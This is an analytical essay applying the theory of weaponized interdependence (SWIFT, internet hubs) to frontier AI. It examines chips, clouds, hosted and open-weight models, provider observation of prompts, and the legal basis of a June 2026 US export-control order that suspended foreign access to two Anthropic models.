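# Weaponized Interdependence Applied to Frontier AI Services

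## What weaponized interdependence means

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over central points in a global network to watch, exclude or coerce others. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the practice in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) and built a theory of it from the history of bank messaging and the internet.

Frontier AI services (access to the most capable AI models or the computing power behind them) are a newer candidate for weaponized interdependence. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days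 later, and Fortune (2026) reported Fable 5's return worldwide. In the meantime, some foreign governments had begun to doubt that they could depend on American AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Can a government use access to frontier AI as leverage over other countries? Does using that leverage push those countries toward substitutes until little leverage is left? Do governments foresee this loss and hold back?

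Farrell and Newman's theory starts from a dispute over sanctions. In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear agreement and reimposed penalties, many of which applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but the leading accounts of globalization did not explain why it could act like one. Farrell and Newman expect networks to become more lopsided as they grow. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the idea of "complex interdependence", thought that lopsidedness would shrink with time, that dependence usually ran in both directions, and that the world had several possible hubs. Anne-Marie Slaughter also thought in terms of networks, but she pictured a web with so many paths between its points that power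 would come from working with others rather than dominating them.

### How networks come to have hubs

A network consists of nodes, which are actors or places, and ties, the connections that carry money, information or goods between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has, so a small bank that exchanges messages with three others has degree three. A hub is a node with a high degree, such as a clearing house that deals with thousands of banks.

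The nodes in a large network rarely have similar degrees. If they did, no state would gain much from having any particular node on its territory. Statisticians can fit various curves to the distribution of degree, such as a power law, a log-normal or a stretched exponential. Farrell and Newman see no need to choose among them, since their argument requires only that the distribution be very unequal, and they offer several reasons why it would be.

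The simplest mechanism is preferential attachment, in which newcomers to a growing network are somewhat more likely to connect to nodes that already have many ties. Suppose the chance of connecting to a node is strictly proportional to its number of ties, and one node has eight ties while another has two. The first is four times as likely to get the new tie. If it does, the odds become nine to two for the next newcomer. A few nodes can pull far ahead this way without anyone planning it.

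Network effects also favor centralization. A service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, so users converge on whichever one is already popular. The firms that run the network find it efficient to route traffic through a few central points. Learning by doing adds to the effect, because central nodes have access to more information and relationships than the rest, and others connect to them to share in the resulting knowledge.

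Leaving an established hub is a coordination problem. Facebook has held off challengers with ostensibly better or more private products because any one person, or even a medium-sized group, loses out by moving unless everyone else moves too. A rival therefore has to be better and persuade a large number of users to switch together. Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist the efforts of individual firms and users over the short to medium term. They describe network structures as "enduring, but not immutable", and they warn that a state that exploits a hub gives others a reason to get away from it.

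In this account, firms centralize because it is cheaper or because they want a monopoly, and governments only later discover that the resulting hubs give them leverage. Most of these hubs are in the advanced industrial economies, above all the United States, because the latest wave of globalization coincided with an American and Western lead in the relevant technologies.

### Watching, cutting off, and what a state needs to do either

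A state can use a hub in two ways. The first, the panopticon effect, is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Because other countries find it hard to communicate or trade without the hub, the state that controls it can learn about dealings it has no part in, including those between two foreign countries.

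The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalize others' use of the hub. It is stronger when the hub is harder to bypass. The idea is older than the term. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications infrastructure of international trade, and it drew up extensive plans to use that monopoly against its enemies' economies.

A state must meet two conditions to weaponize a hub. The first is physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub. Where a hub falls under two jurisdictions, the two governments may have to act together. The second is having laws, agencies and norms that allow the government to make the hub's operators do what it wants. A state can have jurisdiction without these institutions, or have institutions that allow one effect and not the other. EU privacy law, for example, limits the data that commercial internet providers may collect or store,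 so European governments have less data to examine. In finance, the EU also lacks an agency like the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers American sanctions, and so it has had far less success than the US in influencing foreign banks.

The second condition explains why a large economy does not automatically have this power. In an interview for The Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), Newman pointed out that China and Japan both have big markets but in many areas lack the United States' leverage over global networks. They lack what Newman calls "regulatory capacity", the ability to define political objectives, monitor compliance and punish breaches. For example, the German, French and British stock markets did not grow when jurisdiction over them moved from the national to the European level, but Europe gained power because it could now threaten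 to shut a firm out of the whole area.

Control of a hub differs from two more familiar kinds of power. A state with a large domestic market can threaten to close it, and a state that supplies something another country needs and cannot get elsewhere can threaten to stop selling it. Both threats concern the target's dealings with the state that makes them, while control of a hub also affects the target's dealings with everyone else. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the EU had only been able to close their own markets or restrict bilateral ties, their adversaries could readily have turned to other financial partners.

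*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Daniel Drezner's introduction to a 2021 collection of essays on the theory, makes the same distinction by noting that a country has more ways out of a relationship with one partner than out of a system that everyone uses. Drezner defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor gains a "bargaining advantage over others in a contained system" from its position in an embedded network. "Embedded" presumably means that others have built the network into what they do, and "contained" that they cannot easily leave it. This definition is looser than Farrell and Newman's 2019 version, which concerns states with authority over hubs. The difference matters for AI because Drezner's "actor" could just as well be a company that owns a hub.

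Drezner also thinks it matters who built the network. Smaller states are less wary of joining one run by private firms or non-profits than one that belongs to a government or a state company such as Russia's Gazprom, and the longer nobody exploits a network, the more reassuring it looks. This would help explain why hubs are more common in finance and online than in pipelines. He complains, though, that people apply the label too freely, and that to judge by public commentary "anything and everything has been weaponized". He thinks holding a hub makes coercion easier to attempt, against allies as well as enemies, but does not guarantee results. The financial sanctions that the Trump administration had imposed on Iran and Venezuela by the time he wrote had not produced concessions.

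### SWIFT: both effects

The stronger of the two cases in the 2019 article is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries payment instructions between banks. Until the 1970s, banks sent these by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a proprietary replacement and hoped to sell it to other banks. They did not want to depend on a competitor's system, and in 1973 a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

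SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Banks that had tried to avoid depending on one network now depended, like nearly everyone else, on SWIFT. Regulation also encouraged more institutions to join. After SWIFT rejected the French postal service, La Poste, on the grounds that it was not a traditional bank, the European Commission concluded in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to follow an open-access model. As more institutions joined, the disadvantage of staying out grew further.

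Governments were first interested in SWIFT for its data. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier, like a telephone operator, and that the authorities should ask the banks. It kept refusing for most of the decade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena the records, and SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a mirror copy at a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing. When the programme came to light and Europeans objected on civil-liberties grounds, the US government sent Hillary Clinton and Timothy Geithner, then the secretaries of state and the treasury, to defend it. The dominant coalition in EU politics quietly accepted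 the arrangement as long as the Americans shared what they found.

In 2010, by SWIFT's own count, 19 Iranian banks and another 25 institutions relied on its network. In January 2012, a campaign group led by former American diplomats publicly accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme. In February, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself. In March, the EU, under American pressure and with its own concerns about Iran, prohibited financial messaging services from serving the targeted banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's major financial institutions, including its central bank, lost access to the international payment system. Iran's foreign minister made ending the ban a top priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 agreement included it. It is harder to say how much the disconnection contributed to that agreement,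 because it reinforced existing sanctions.

Farrell and Newman argue that cutting Iranian institutions off from SWIFT in 2012 required both the EU and the United States. The EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and the United States might have struggled to act alone against concerted European opposition because SWIFT has its headquarters in Europe. In 2018, however, an American threat against SWIFT seems to have been enough. The United States threatened to reimpose the restrictions, the EU resisted, and SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions anyway, saying that it did so for the stability of the financial system.

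### The internet: surveillance without exclusion

The internet developed hubs even though its engineers designed it as a distributed network, in which servers route data around blockages. In the 1990s many people, including President Bill Clinton, thought it was effectively impossible to control, but its physical and commercial layers became centralized. Farrell and Newman report that about 300 cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental traffic. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near the Egyptian coast, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia lost their connections. Exchange points in major cities handle most domestic traffic in the United States and Europe, and a few American companies came to dominate search, social media and cloud computing. The article also cites an estimate from a local magazine that 70 percent of the world's web traffic passes through data centres in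 Northern Virginia. That figure is best taken as a rough indication.

The United States made full use of the panopticon effect. Under the PRISM programme, it had substantial legal authority to make technology companies hand over records about people outside the country. It also had telecommunications companies such as AT&T copy data in bulk from the internet's backbone, and it collected more from exchange points and landing stations for undersea cables. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said, "This is a home game for us." European governments also spied, but they lacked that advantage and relied heavily on what the United States was willing to share.

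To exclude foreign targets from the banking network, the US Treasury could regulate it through American correspondent banks, which handle transactions on behalf of foreign ones. The government had no comparable way to make internet companies drop a foreign business or user. Since the 1990s, US policy had deliberately left these companies to regulate themselves, and Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act had shielded them from liability for what their users posted. The government therefore had jurisdiction over the internet's hubs but lacked the institutions to close them to others. This makes the case useful to the theory, since the outcome differed from that in banking even though American market size and military strength were the same.

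The United States also did not want to close them. Successive administrations believed that an open internet spread democracy and served American companies, and that other states would be more willing to accept controls on the internet if they saw it as a tool of American influence. Where sanctions law did apply to technology companies, the government wrote exceptions so that they could keep services open in countries like Iran. Farrell and Newman give both inability and unwillingness as explanations, but we cannot separate the two in this case because either would leave the same record. This may not matter much for their purposes, but it matters a good deal for anyone who wants to know whether governments refrain from cutoffs because they foresee the harm to themselves.

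Institutions can also change, or officials can stretch them. The June 2026 order rested on export-control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described extending that law to the mere use of an AI model as unprecedented. A constraint that held for search engines and social networks in 2010 may therefore be a poor guide to AI companies now.

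Farrell and Newman present their two cases as a "plausibility probe", which seems the right weight to give them. They chose the cases themselves, and the United States is the main actor in both. The histories show in some detail that the mechanism can work, but not how often a hub gives a state this much power, or for how long.

### Oil, and how customers get AI

Many vital goods have no hub. "Weaponized Interdependence" gives the example of oil, which has no single point of control because the international market has enough sellers and buyers can switch among them easily enough. (The paper allows that the strategic questions around oil may be more complex, and cites work on Iran's threat to the Strait of Hormuz.) The same is true of any commodity that has many suppliers and needs no network infrastructure. A country can depend heavily on such a good without any one state being able to cut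 it off, so AI's importance to its users does not by itself make it a chokepoint.

A government's power over a frontier AI service depends a good deal on how customers get the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's or a cloud company's machines, and customers use it over the internet. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted, so Anthropic could withdraw them quickly. It received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced the same day that it was removing access. Earlier American interventions had dealt with the chips, capital or model weights behind frontier AI. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) observes that this one reached named commercial models that customers were already using. Hosting also makes the panopticon effect possible in principle. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could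 investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and a government might demand that data.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The download contains the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A government can forbid the next release, but no provider can switch off the copies already in circulation. Running them still takes compute, the specialized chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A hosted service includes compute, but users of an open-weight model have to obtain it separately, so they may still depend on a hub, one that controls chips rather than the model.

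## Which parts of the AI supply chain are chokepoints

Using a frontier model requires chips, a data centre to run them in and the model itself. Each has a different supply structure, so a country can be safe from a cutoff at one layer and exposed at another. Counting the two forms of model separately, there are four layers to test: chips, data centres, hosted models and open-weight models.

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three conditions for a true chokepoint. One country, or a coalition of close allies, must dominate the market. Buyers must be unable to find substitutes in the short term. The controlling country must also be able to inflict a lot of pain while suffering little itself. The required market share is high. Traders use the dollar in nearly 90 percent of foreign-exchange transactions, but the United States buys only about 13 percent of the world's imports,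 so a country that faces American tariffs can still sell to nearly everyone else. Even a large share is not enough if the good is easy to make. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three quarters of its medical masks from China, and shelves emptied when China curbed exports, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

None of these conditions requires a network, although Fishman notes that network effects make services harder to replace. The table combines the conditions on market share and substitutes with Farrell and Newman's concern with jurisdiction and observation, and shows how soon users would feel a cutoff.

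| Layer | Concentration of supply | Who has jurisdiction | Nearest substitute | When users feel a cutoff | Can the supplier's government observe use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Near monopolies: Nvidia in AI chips, ASML in the most advanced machines | The US over Nvidia; the Netherlands over ASML, under US pressure | Chinese equipment that is not yet ready for production | Over months or years, since installed chips keep working | Hardly |
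| Cloud data centres | Three American companies have about two thirds of the market | The US over the owners, the host country over the buildings | Chinese clouds or small local ones | Within minutes | Yes, through stored data and usage records |
| Hosted frontier models | A few competing American labs | The US | Another American lab, or an open-weight model some months behind | The same day | Yes, through prompts, logs and identity checks |
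| Open-weight models | Several publishers, the best of them mostly Chinese | China over most future releases, nobody over copies already downloaded | Another open-weight model | Existing copies keep working | Not on the user's own machines |

### Chips and chipmaking equipment

Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent. The most advanced chips also depend on machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, reports that ASML sells only about 40 of its most advanced systems a year, starting at roughly $220 million each. Nikon and Canon no longer compete with ASML in EUV, and developing a replacement supplier would take years.

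The Netherlands has formal jurisdiction over ASML, but Dutch decisions about exports have at times followed American security policy. According to Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, ASML may not sell extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China because of US pressure on Europe. In October 2026 Congress was advancing the MATCH Act, which would also stop ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling China the older deep ultraviolet machines. China is developing its own immersion lithography tools, which are of this older type, but Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, judges that they are not yet ready for production.

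American officials saw chips as a way to control AI well before the order against Anthropic. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a plan to restrict the sale and use of advanced chips around the world. Farrell wrote at the time that the plan aimed to keep the most advanced AI away from China, and to leave most countries with some access so that big American firms would not protest too loudly about losing their export markets (quoted in New Savanna's *Henry Farrell*, 2025).

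A chip cutoff works slowly. The target keeps the chips it has and falls behind as others buy more. Sim and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train frontier models doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, if a country has just enough chips to train a frontier model today and gets no more, in 20 months it will have only a sixteenth of the compute it needs. That is a serious loss, but it comes too slowly to be much help to a government that wants a concession by next week. Chips also offer little to a government that wants information, since the seller does not ordinarily see what the buyer computes.

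China could respond in kind, because it has nearly 90 percent of the world's capacity to process rare earths, which ORF Middle East (2026) lists among the materials that chipmakers use. Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan think governments have become fixated on counting the leverage they have and the leverage others have over them. This "chokepoint view", as they call it, neglects what happens when many countries build up such power at once. The three scholars expect a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself makes the others feel threatened. A ranking of layers by strength is open to the same criticism, because what a government could do is a poor guide to whether doing it would be wise.

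### Cloud data centres

Many organizations rent computing power from a cloud company instead of buying their own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of the world's enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Shifts in their individual shares matter to the companies but make little difference to American leverage, because a customer who leaves Amazon for Google is still with an American company. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29 percent, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). A year later Amazon had lost three points and Google had gained three (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026), which would put them at about 26 and 16 percent of a market worth $168 billion a quarter.

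Two thirds of the market is well short of the 90 percent in Fishman's best examples. A country that lost access to the American clouds could in principle turn to Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent, but an American ally may not want to, and it has few other options. In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 percent of cloud revenue. Sim and colleagues cite the collapse of UKCloud, a British-owned provider, as a sign of how hard it is for a small company to compete in a business with such large economies of scale.

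A cloud cutoff would take effect quickly. On 7 December 2021, an accidental outage at one Amazon data centre in Virginia stopped robot vacuum cleaners, froze banking apps and halted warehouses. In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2025) use the outage to suggest what a deliberate cutoff might do to a country that relied on the cloud, though they consider a complete and sustained loss of access very unlikely.

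The study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues is the most direct attempt to apply Farrell and Newman's theory to cloud computing, and it changes how the theory identifies hubs. In 2019, Farrell and Newman mostly looked for hubs on a state's own territory, such as exchange points or cable landing stations. Cloud data centres are spread around the world, but very few companies own them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues therefore borrow a distinction from Gjesvik's study of undersea cables, between networks that are centralized in geography and networks that are centralized in ownership. When ownership is centralized, the company is the hub and its home state has the leverage over others, so a data centre in Frankfurt can be an American hub if an American company owns it.

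To find out why countries rely on American or Chinese cloud providers, researchers counted the "availability zones" of the three largest providers from each country in October 2023. A zone is roughly one to three large data centres with their power and cooling. They found 526 zones, of which 73 were in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other countries and territories. American companies owned 219 (69 percent) of those 316. Malaysia and Thailand had only Chinese zones, and Switzerland had only American ones.

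They then modelled the odds that a zone in a third country was American rather than Chinese. A shift of one standard deviation in imports toward the United States multiplied the odds by about 1.46, and an equal shift toward security cooperation with the United States multiplied them by 1.35. A similar shift toward a history of military disputes with the United States multiplied them by 0.67, which would lower an even chance of being American to about 40 percent. Exports made no discernible difference. Taiwan, which imports much more from China than from the United States but had only American zones, illustrates the role of security.

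Lehdonvirta and colleagues infer that third countries have a real choice, and that their governments steer away from hubs controlled by a hostile state. If the great powers had succeeded in pushing their clouds into the countries they were threatening, conflict with a power should have been associated with more attachment to its clouds. Their inference seems plausible to a point, but cloud companies may themselves avoid hostile countries, and sanctions may keep them out, and either would produce the same pattern. The data also come from a single date, and the associations are no longer statistically significant when the model gives each country its own baseline.

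If Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins are right, the cloud is a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT was in 2012, because there are two sets of hubs to choose from. The choice is still narrow, since European providers have been too small to compete. It may be even narrower for AI, which needs specialized chips that most data centres lack. The same researchers also made a first attempt to map where public clouds keep these chips, reasoning that states hosting them are better placed to impose rules on AI. Deloitte reports that research from the Oxford Internet Institute found public AI compute in only 34 countries and compute fit for training in only 24, with American and Chinese companies managing 90 percent of the total. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* cites an estimate that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China another 15 percent.

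### Several labs, one government

Several American labs compete hard to sell hosted frontier models, which would ordinarily protect customers. If one lab raises its prices or shuts down, its foreign customers can switch to another, so no single lab can dictate terms to a foreign government. But if the US government orders all the labs to stop serving foreigners, those customers have no American lab to switch to. Whether a service is a chokepoint depends on how many governments have authority over its suppliers, and here only one does. Dollar payments work in much the same way, since many American banks compete for the business but the Treasury can regulate all of them.

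The government did not use this joint power in June 2026, because its order covered only two models from one company. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) describes a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a whole company in Berlin losing access at once, but all of them could still have turned to another American lab. The episode therefore shows how fast a hosted model can be cut off, but it is much weaker evidence of the damage a cutoff by every lab would do. The order also fell short of Fishman's third condition, that the controlling country should suffer little, because Anthropic had to switch the models off for Americans too.

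American labs come close to a monopoly only if the market is limited to the very best models, and they are far from one if it includes every model good enough for ordinary office work. Sim and colleagues count 40 leading models from the United States by 2025, 15 from China and three from Europe, which gives the United States 69 percent. But on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many models through one connection, Chinese models' share of weekly traffic rose from under 2 percent in October 2024 to over 45 percent by April 2026, according to ORF Middle East. OpenRouter's customers like to shop around, so this probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

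Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, uses the word "chokepoint" in a different sense. Corrigan lists four in the AI industry (computing resources, data, access to models and the distribution of products) that large technology companies might use against smaller rivals. Such power helps a state only when the state can direct the companies. Legal Theory Blog's *Heath on the Chokepoint State* (2026) summarizes a paper in which the law professor J. Benton Heath argues that the second Trump administration is making it a central purpose of government to create and control key points in financial and data networks, in order to punish adversaries and reward allies. According to Heath, administrations of both parties had used the same techniques before.

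### How good a substitute is an open-weight model?

A country that lost access to every American hosted model could fall back on open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates models, tested DeepSeek's V4 after its release in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 cost about a seventh as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Kimi K2.6, from another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, briefly led one ranking of open-weight models in April. The eight-month estimate predates Fable 5, and the gap may have grown or shrunk since.

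An eight-month lag matters little to some customers. ORF Middle East argues that open-weight models only have to be good enough, that Chinese ones already are for most business tasks, and that customers then choose on price. A firm that summarizes insurance claims, for example, can fall back on last year's performance and barely notice.

Computer security is different, because an attacker with the newest model may find flaws that a defender with an older one misses. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to only about 50 organizations, after the model had found vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system that had survived 27 years of expert testing. Germany's Bundesbank publicly called for European access, which it would probably not have done if it thought freely downloadable models were adequate. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting about the threat,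 and a Singaporean minister told parliament that the country should not count on early access to every frontier model. Hosted models therefore seem to be a chokepoint for a few demanding uses, but it is doubtful whether they are one for other uses.

Open-weight models make a poor chokepoint. China has authority over most of the leading publishers and could stop them from releasing new versions, but it cannot recall copies that people already have. Users still face other risks, because they rarely know what data went into a model and an open licence does not rule out a hidden backdoor. They also need somewhere to run the model. In April 2026 Alibaba announced a partnership with Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, to run its Qwen 3.6 Plus on Western infrastructure. Customers who use a Chinese model this way again depend on machines that the US government can reach.

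### What the provider can see

A SWIFT payment message shows who is paying whom and how much, while a prompt can contain a draft contract, a company's source code or a question a ministry would not want to ask in public. Rohozinski gives the example of a foreign government that uses an American model to assess its exposure to American sanctions. Its prompts could show the United States which sanctions it feared most.

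How much of this a government could obtain depends first on what the provider keeps. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5, about a month of a customer's prompts may exist at any time. Usage logs, which record who used the service, when and how much, can also be useful. CSIS's *An Overview of Global Cloud Competition* says that patterns of cloud use may have intelligence value even if the data are encrypted. For instance, a government might want to know about a sudden rise in activity at a defence contractor.

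Identity checks attach names to these records. OpenAI vets people who want its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and Anthropic chose the organizations that got Mythos Preview. Such checks have a good safety rationale, but they would also make cutoffs easier to target. In June 2026, Anthropic had no way to block foreigners without also blocking Americans, but a provider that had verified every customer's nationality could have done so. The panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect thus depend partly on the same information, and a government that wanted more selective cutoffs would have a reason to ask for more of it.

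The CLOUD Act of 2018 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can let US authorities obtain data that American companies hold, wherever the data centre is. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that observers think China's National Intelligence Law has comparable effects. None of this is evidence that American agencies have collected foreign customers' prompts from AI labs. CSIS argues that American providers want to show their independence from the government to protect their global market. Internet companies had the same incentive in the years of PRISM, but they still had to hand over records.

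Running an open-weight model on one's own machines avoids this kind of observation because the publisher receives no prompts. Running the same model in a foreign cloud gives up part of that protection.

### Scale, network effects and the cost of leaving

The main objection to calling AI models hubs is that their users have little to do with one another. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks are on it, but a law firm in Madrid gets much the same answers from a model whether ten other firms use it or ten thousand. Corrigan attributes the big AI companies' advantage to the organization of the supply chain, the economics of development and an industry-wide belief that bigger is better. These are mostly matters of scale and cost, which explain why so few companies can build a frontier model but not why a customer would have to stay with one.

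If that is right, AI services largely lack the coordination problem that protects SWIFT. Banks would all have to leave SWIFT together, so it could probably survive the arrival of an equally good rival, but an AI lab could start losing customers the same week because the firm in Madrid can change supplier without waiting for anyone else. Sim and colleagues judge that exposure is only moderate at this level, in part because services such as OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock let a developer switch between models through a single interface.

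A market concentrated by cost can still be a chokepoint. A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production, according to Fishman, and a buyer who is cut off in the meantime is in serious trouble. Farrell calls ASML a chokepoint simply because no other company can build its machines. That stretches the 2019 theory, which distinguishes control of a hub from the power of a state that sells something others cannot get elsewhere. The stretch may be reasonable, but the two kinds of power end differently. A seller's power lasts until somebody else learns to make the product, while control of a hub lasts until its users agree to leave together. If American power over models is a seller's power, it depends on the labs' lead, which was about eight months in the spring of 2026.

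However, customers rarely buy a model on its own. They get it through a cloud where they already keep their data, inside software their staff already use, or as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with access to the company's files and tools. Replacing the model behind a chat window may take an afternoon, but replacing an agent means connecting the new one to every system it needs, setting its permissions again and testing whether it does the work properly. The labs appear to understand the value of being hard to replace. On 4 May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced ventures with private-equity firms, worth $1.5 billion and $10 billion respectively, which ORF Middle East interprets as a way to secure the hundreds of companies those firms control as captive customers.

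The evidence for this reply is strongest for the cloud. Fewer than 1 percent of British cloud customers switch provider in a year, and 59 percent of organizations name the difficulty and expense of switching as their main concern about the market. Sim and colleagues describe much of this dependence as architectural rather than contractual, because customers have built their own systems out of the provider's particular services. Better contract terms would not remove that dependence. For hosted models, the reply applies to agents and built-in tools but not to a program that only sends text to a model and gets text back. It applies little to open-weight models, since a customer who has built an agent around one can keep running it whatever the publisher does. It hardly applies to chips, where the obstacle is that nobody else can make them.

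Even where the reply holds, it describes a switching cost, not a network effect, because each customer can switch on its own. A foreign ministry worried about a cutoff could spend a year moving its agents to another model and succeed, even if no other ministry did the same. By contrast, a bank that left SWIFT by itself could not easily send payments.

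## The US power to order a cutoff, and its use in June 2026

American jurisdiction over the leading AI labs gives the US government little leverage unless it can also legally force them to drop foreign customers. Farrell and Newman found that the government lacked that power over internet companies in the years they studied. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as though export-control law gave it that power over AI labs.

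### The legal route

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which sensitive items Americans may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". In the regulations, "technology" roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use such items. For some items and destinations, the exporter needs a licence, which BIS can refuse.

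If a company in California gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its office, US regulations treat this as an export to India, even though nothing has crossed a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule applies to people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so an order that relies on it can cover foreigners inside the United States, including an AI lab's own researchers.

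BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed letter". The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as fairly routine in the chip trade, where the Commerce Department has used them to restrict sales to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step toward a public rule. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

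In the letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no licence, so it had to stop, although the letter did not formally impose a ban. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

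Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the order could reach well beyond people who log in to a chatbot. If a company's sales software or coding tools send requests to Fable automatically, a foreign employee's use of them might also count as an export.

### Whether using a model is an export

The government might claim the power to control any of three things: the model's weights (its parameters), the dangerous content it can produce, or any use of it at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the weights fit export law best, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Some of those employees might be the best able to fix whatever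 worried the government.

Outputs are a harder case, because an answer that gives a foreign user the information needed to build a controlled item could itself count as technology. On this theory, the government would have to identify which controlled items the answers help with, and Lutnick's letter did not. It covered any use of the two models by any foreign user.

The remaining issue is access, where the department's own past positions count against it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that all three are still on the bureau's website. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable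 users see its replies but not its weights, architecture or code.

The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, access starts to look like a transfer. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work back from it to the source code. This seems a good response, though a court might consider copying a frontier model more serious than reconstructing an ordinary program.

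The order also relies on a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries, which does not obviously justify cutting off a user in Canada. Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory authority.

Congress has considered the same gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown infers from it that legislators thought BIS needed more authority to control remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

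The government could also have used Treasury sanctions. Its sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, which sets a precedent for cutting a country off from remotely hosted software. But the law behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, but he wrote before the letter became public. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay could examine its wording, and both found the department's position novel and hard to reconcile with its earlier ones. They are probably right about access. The department's authority over the weights looks much easier to defend legally, but using it would not have cut off many customers.

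### From the executive order to the shutdown

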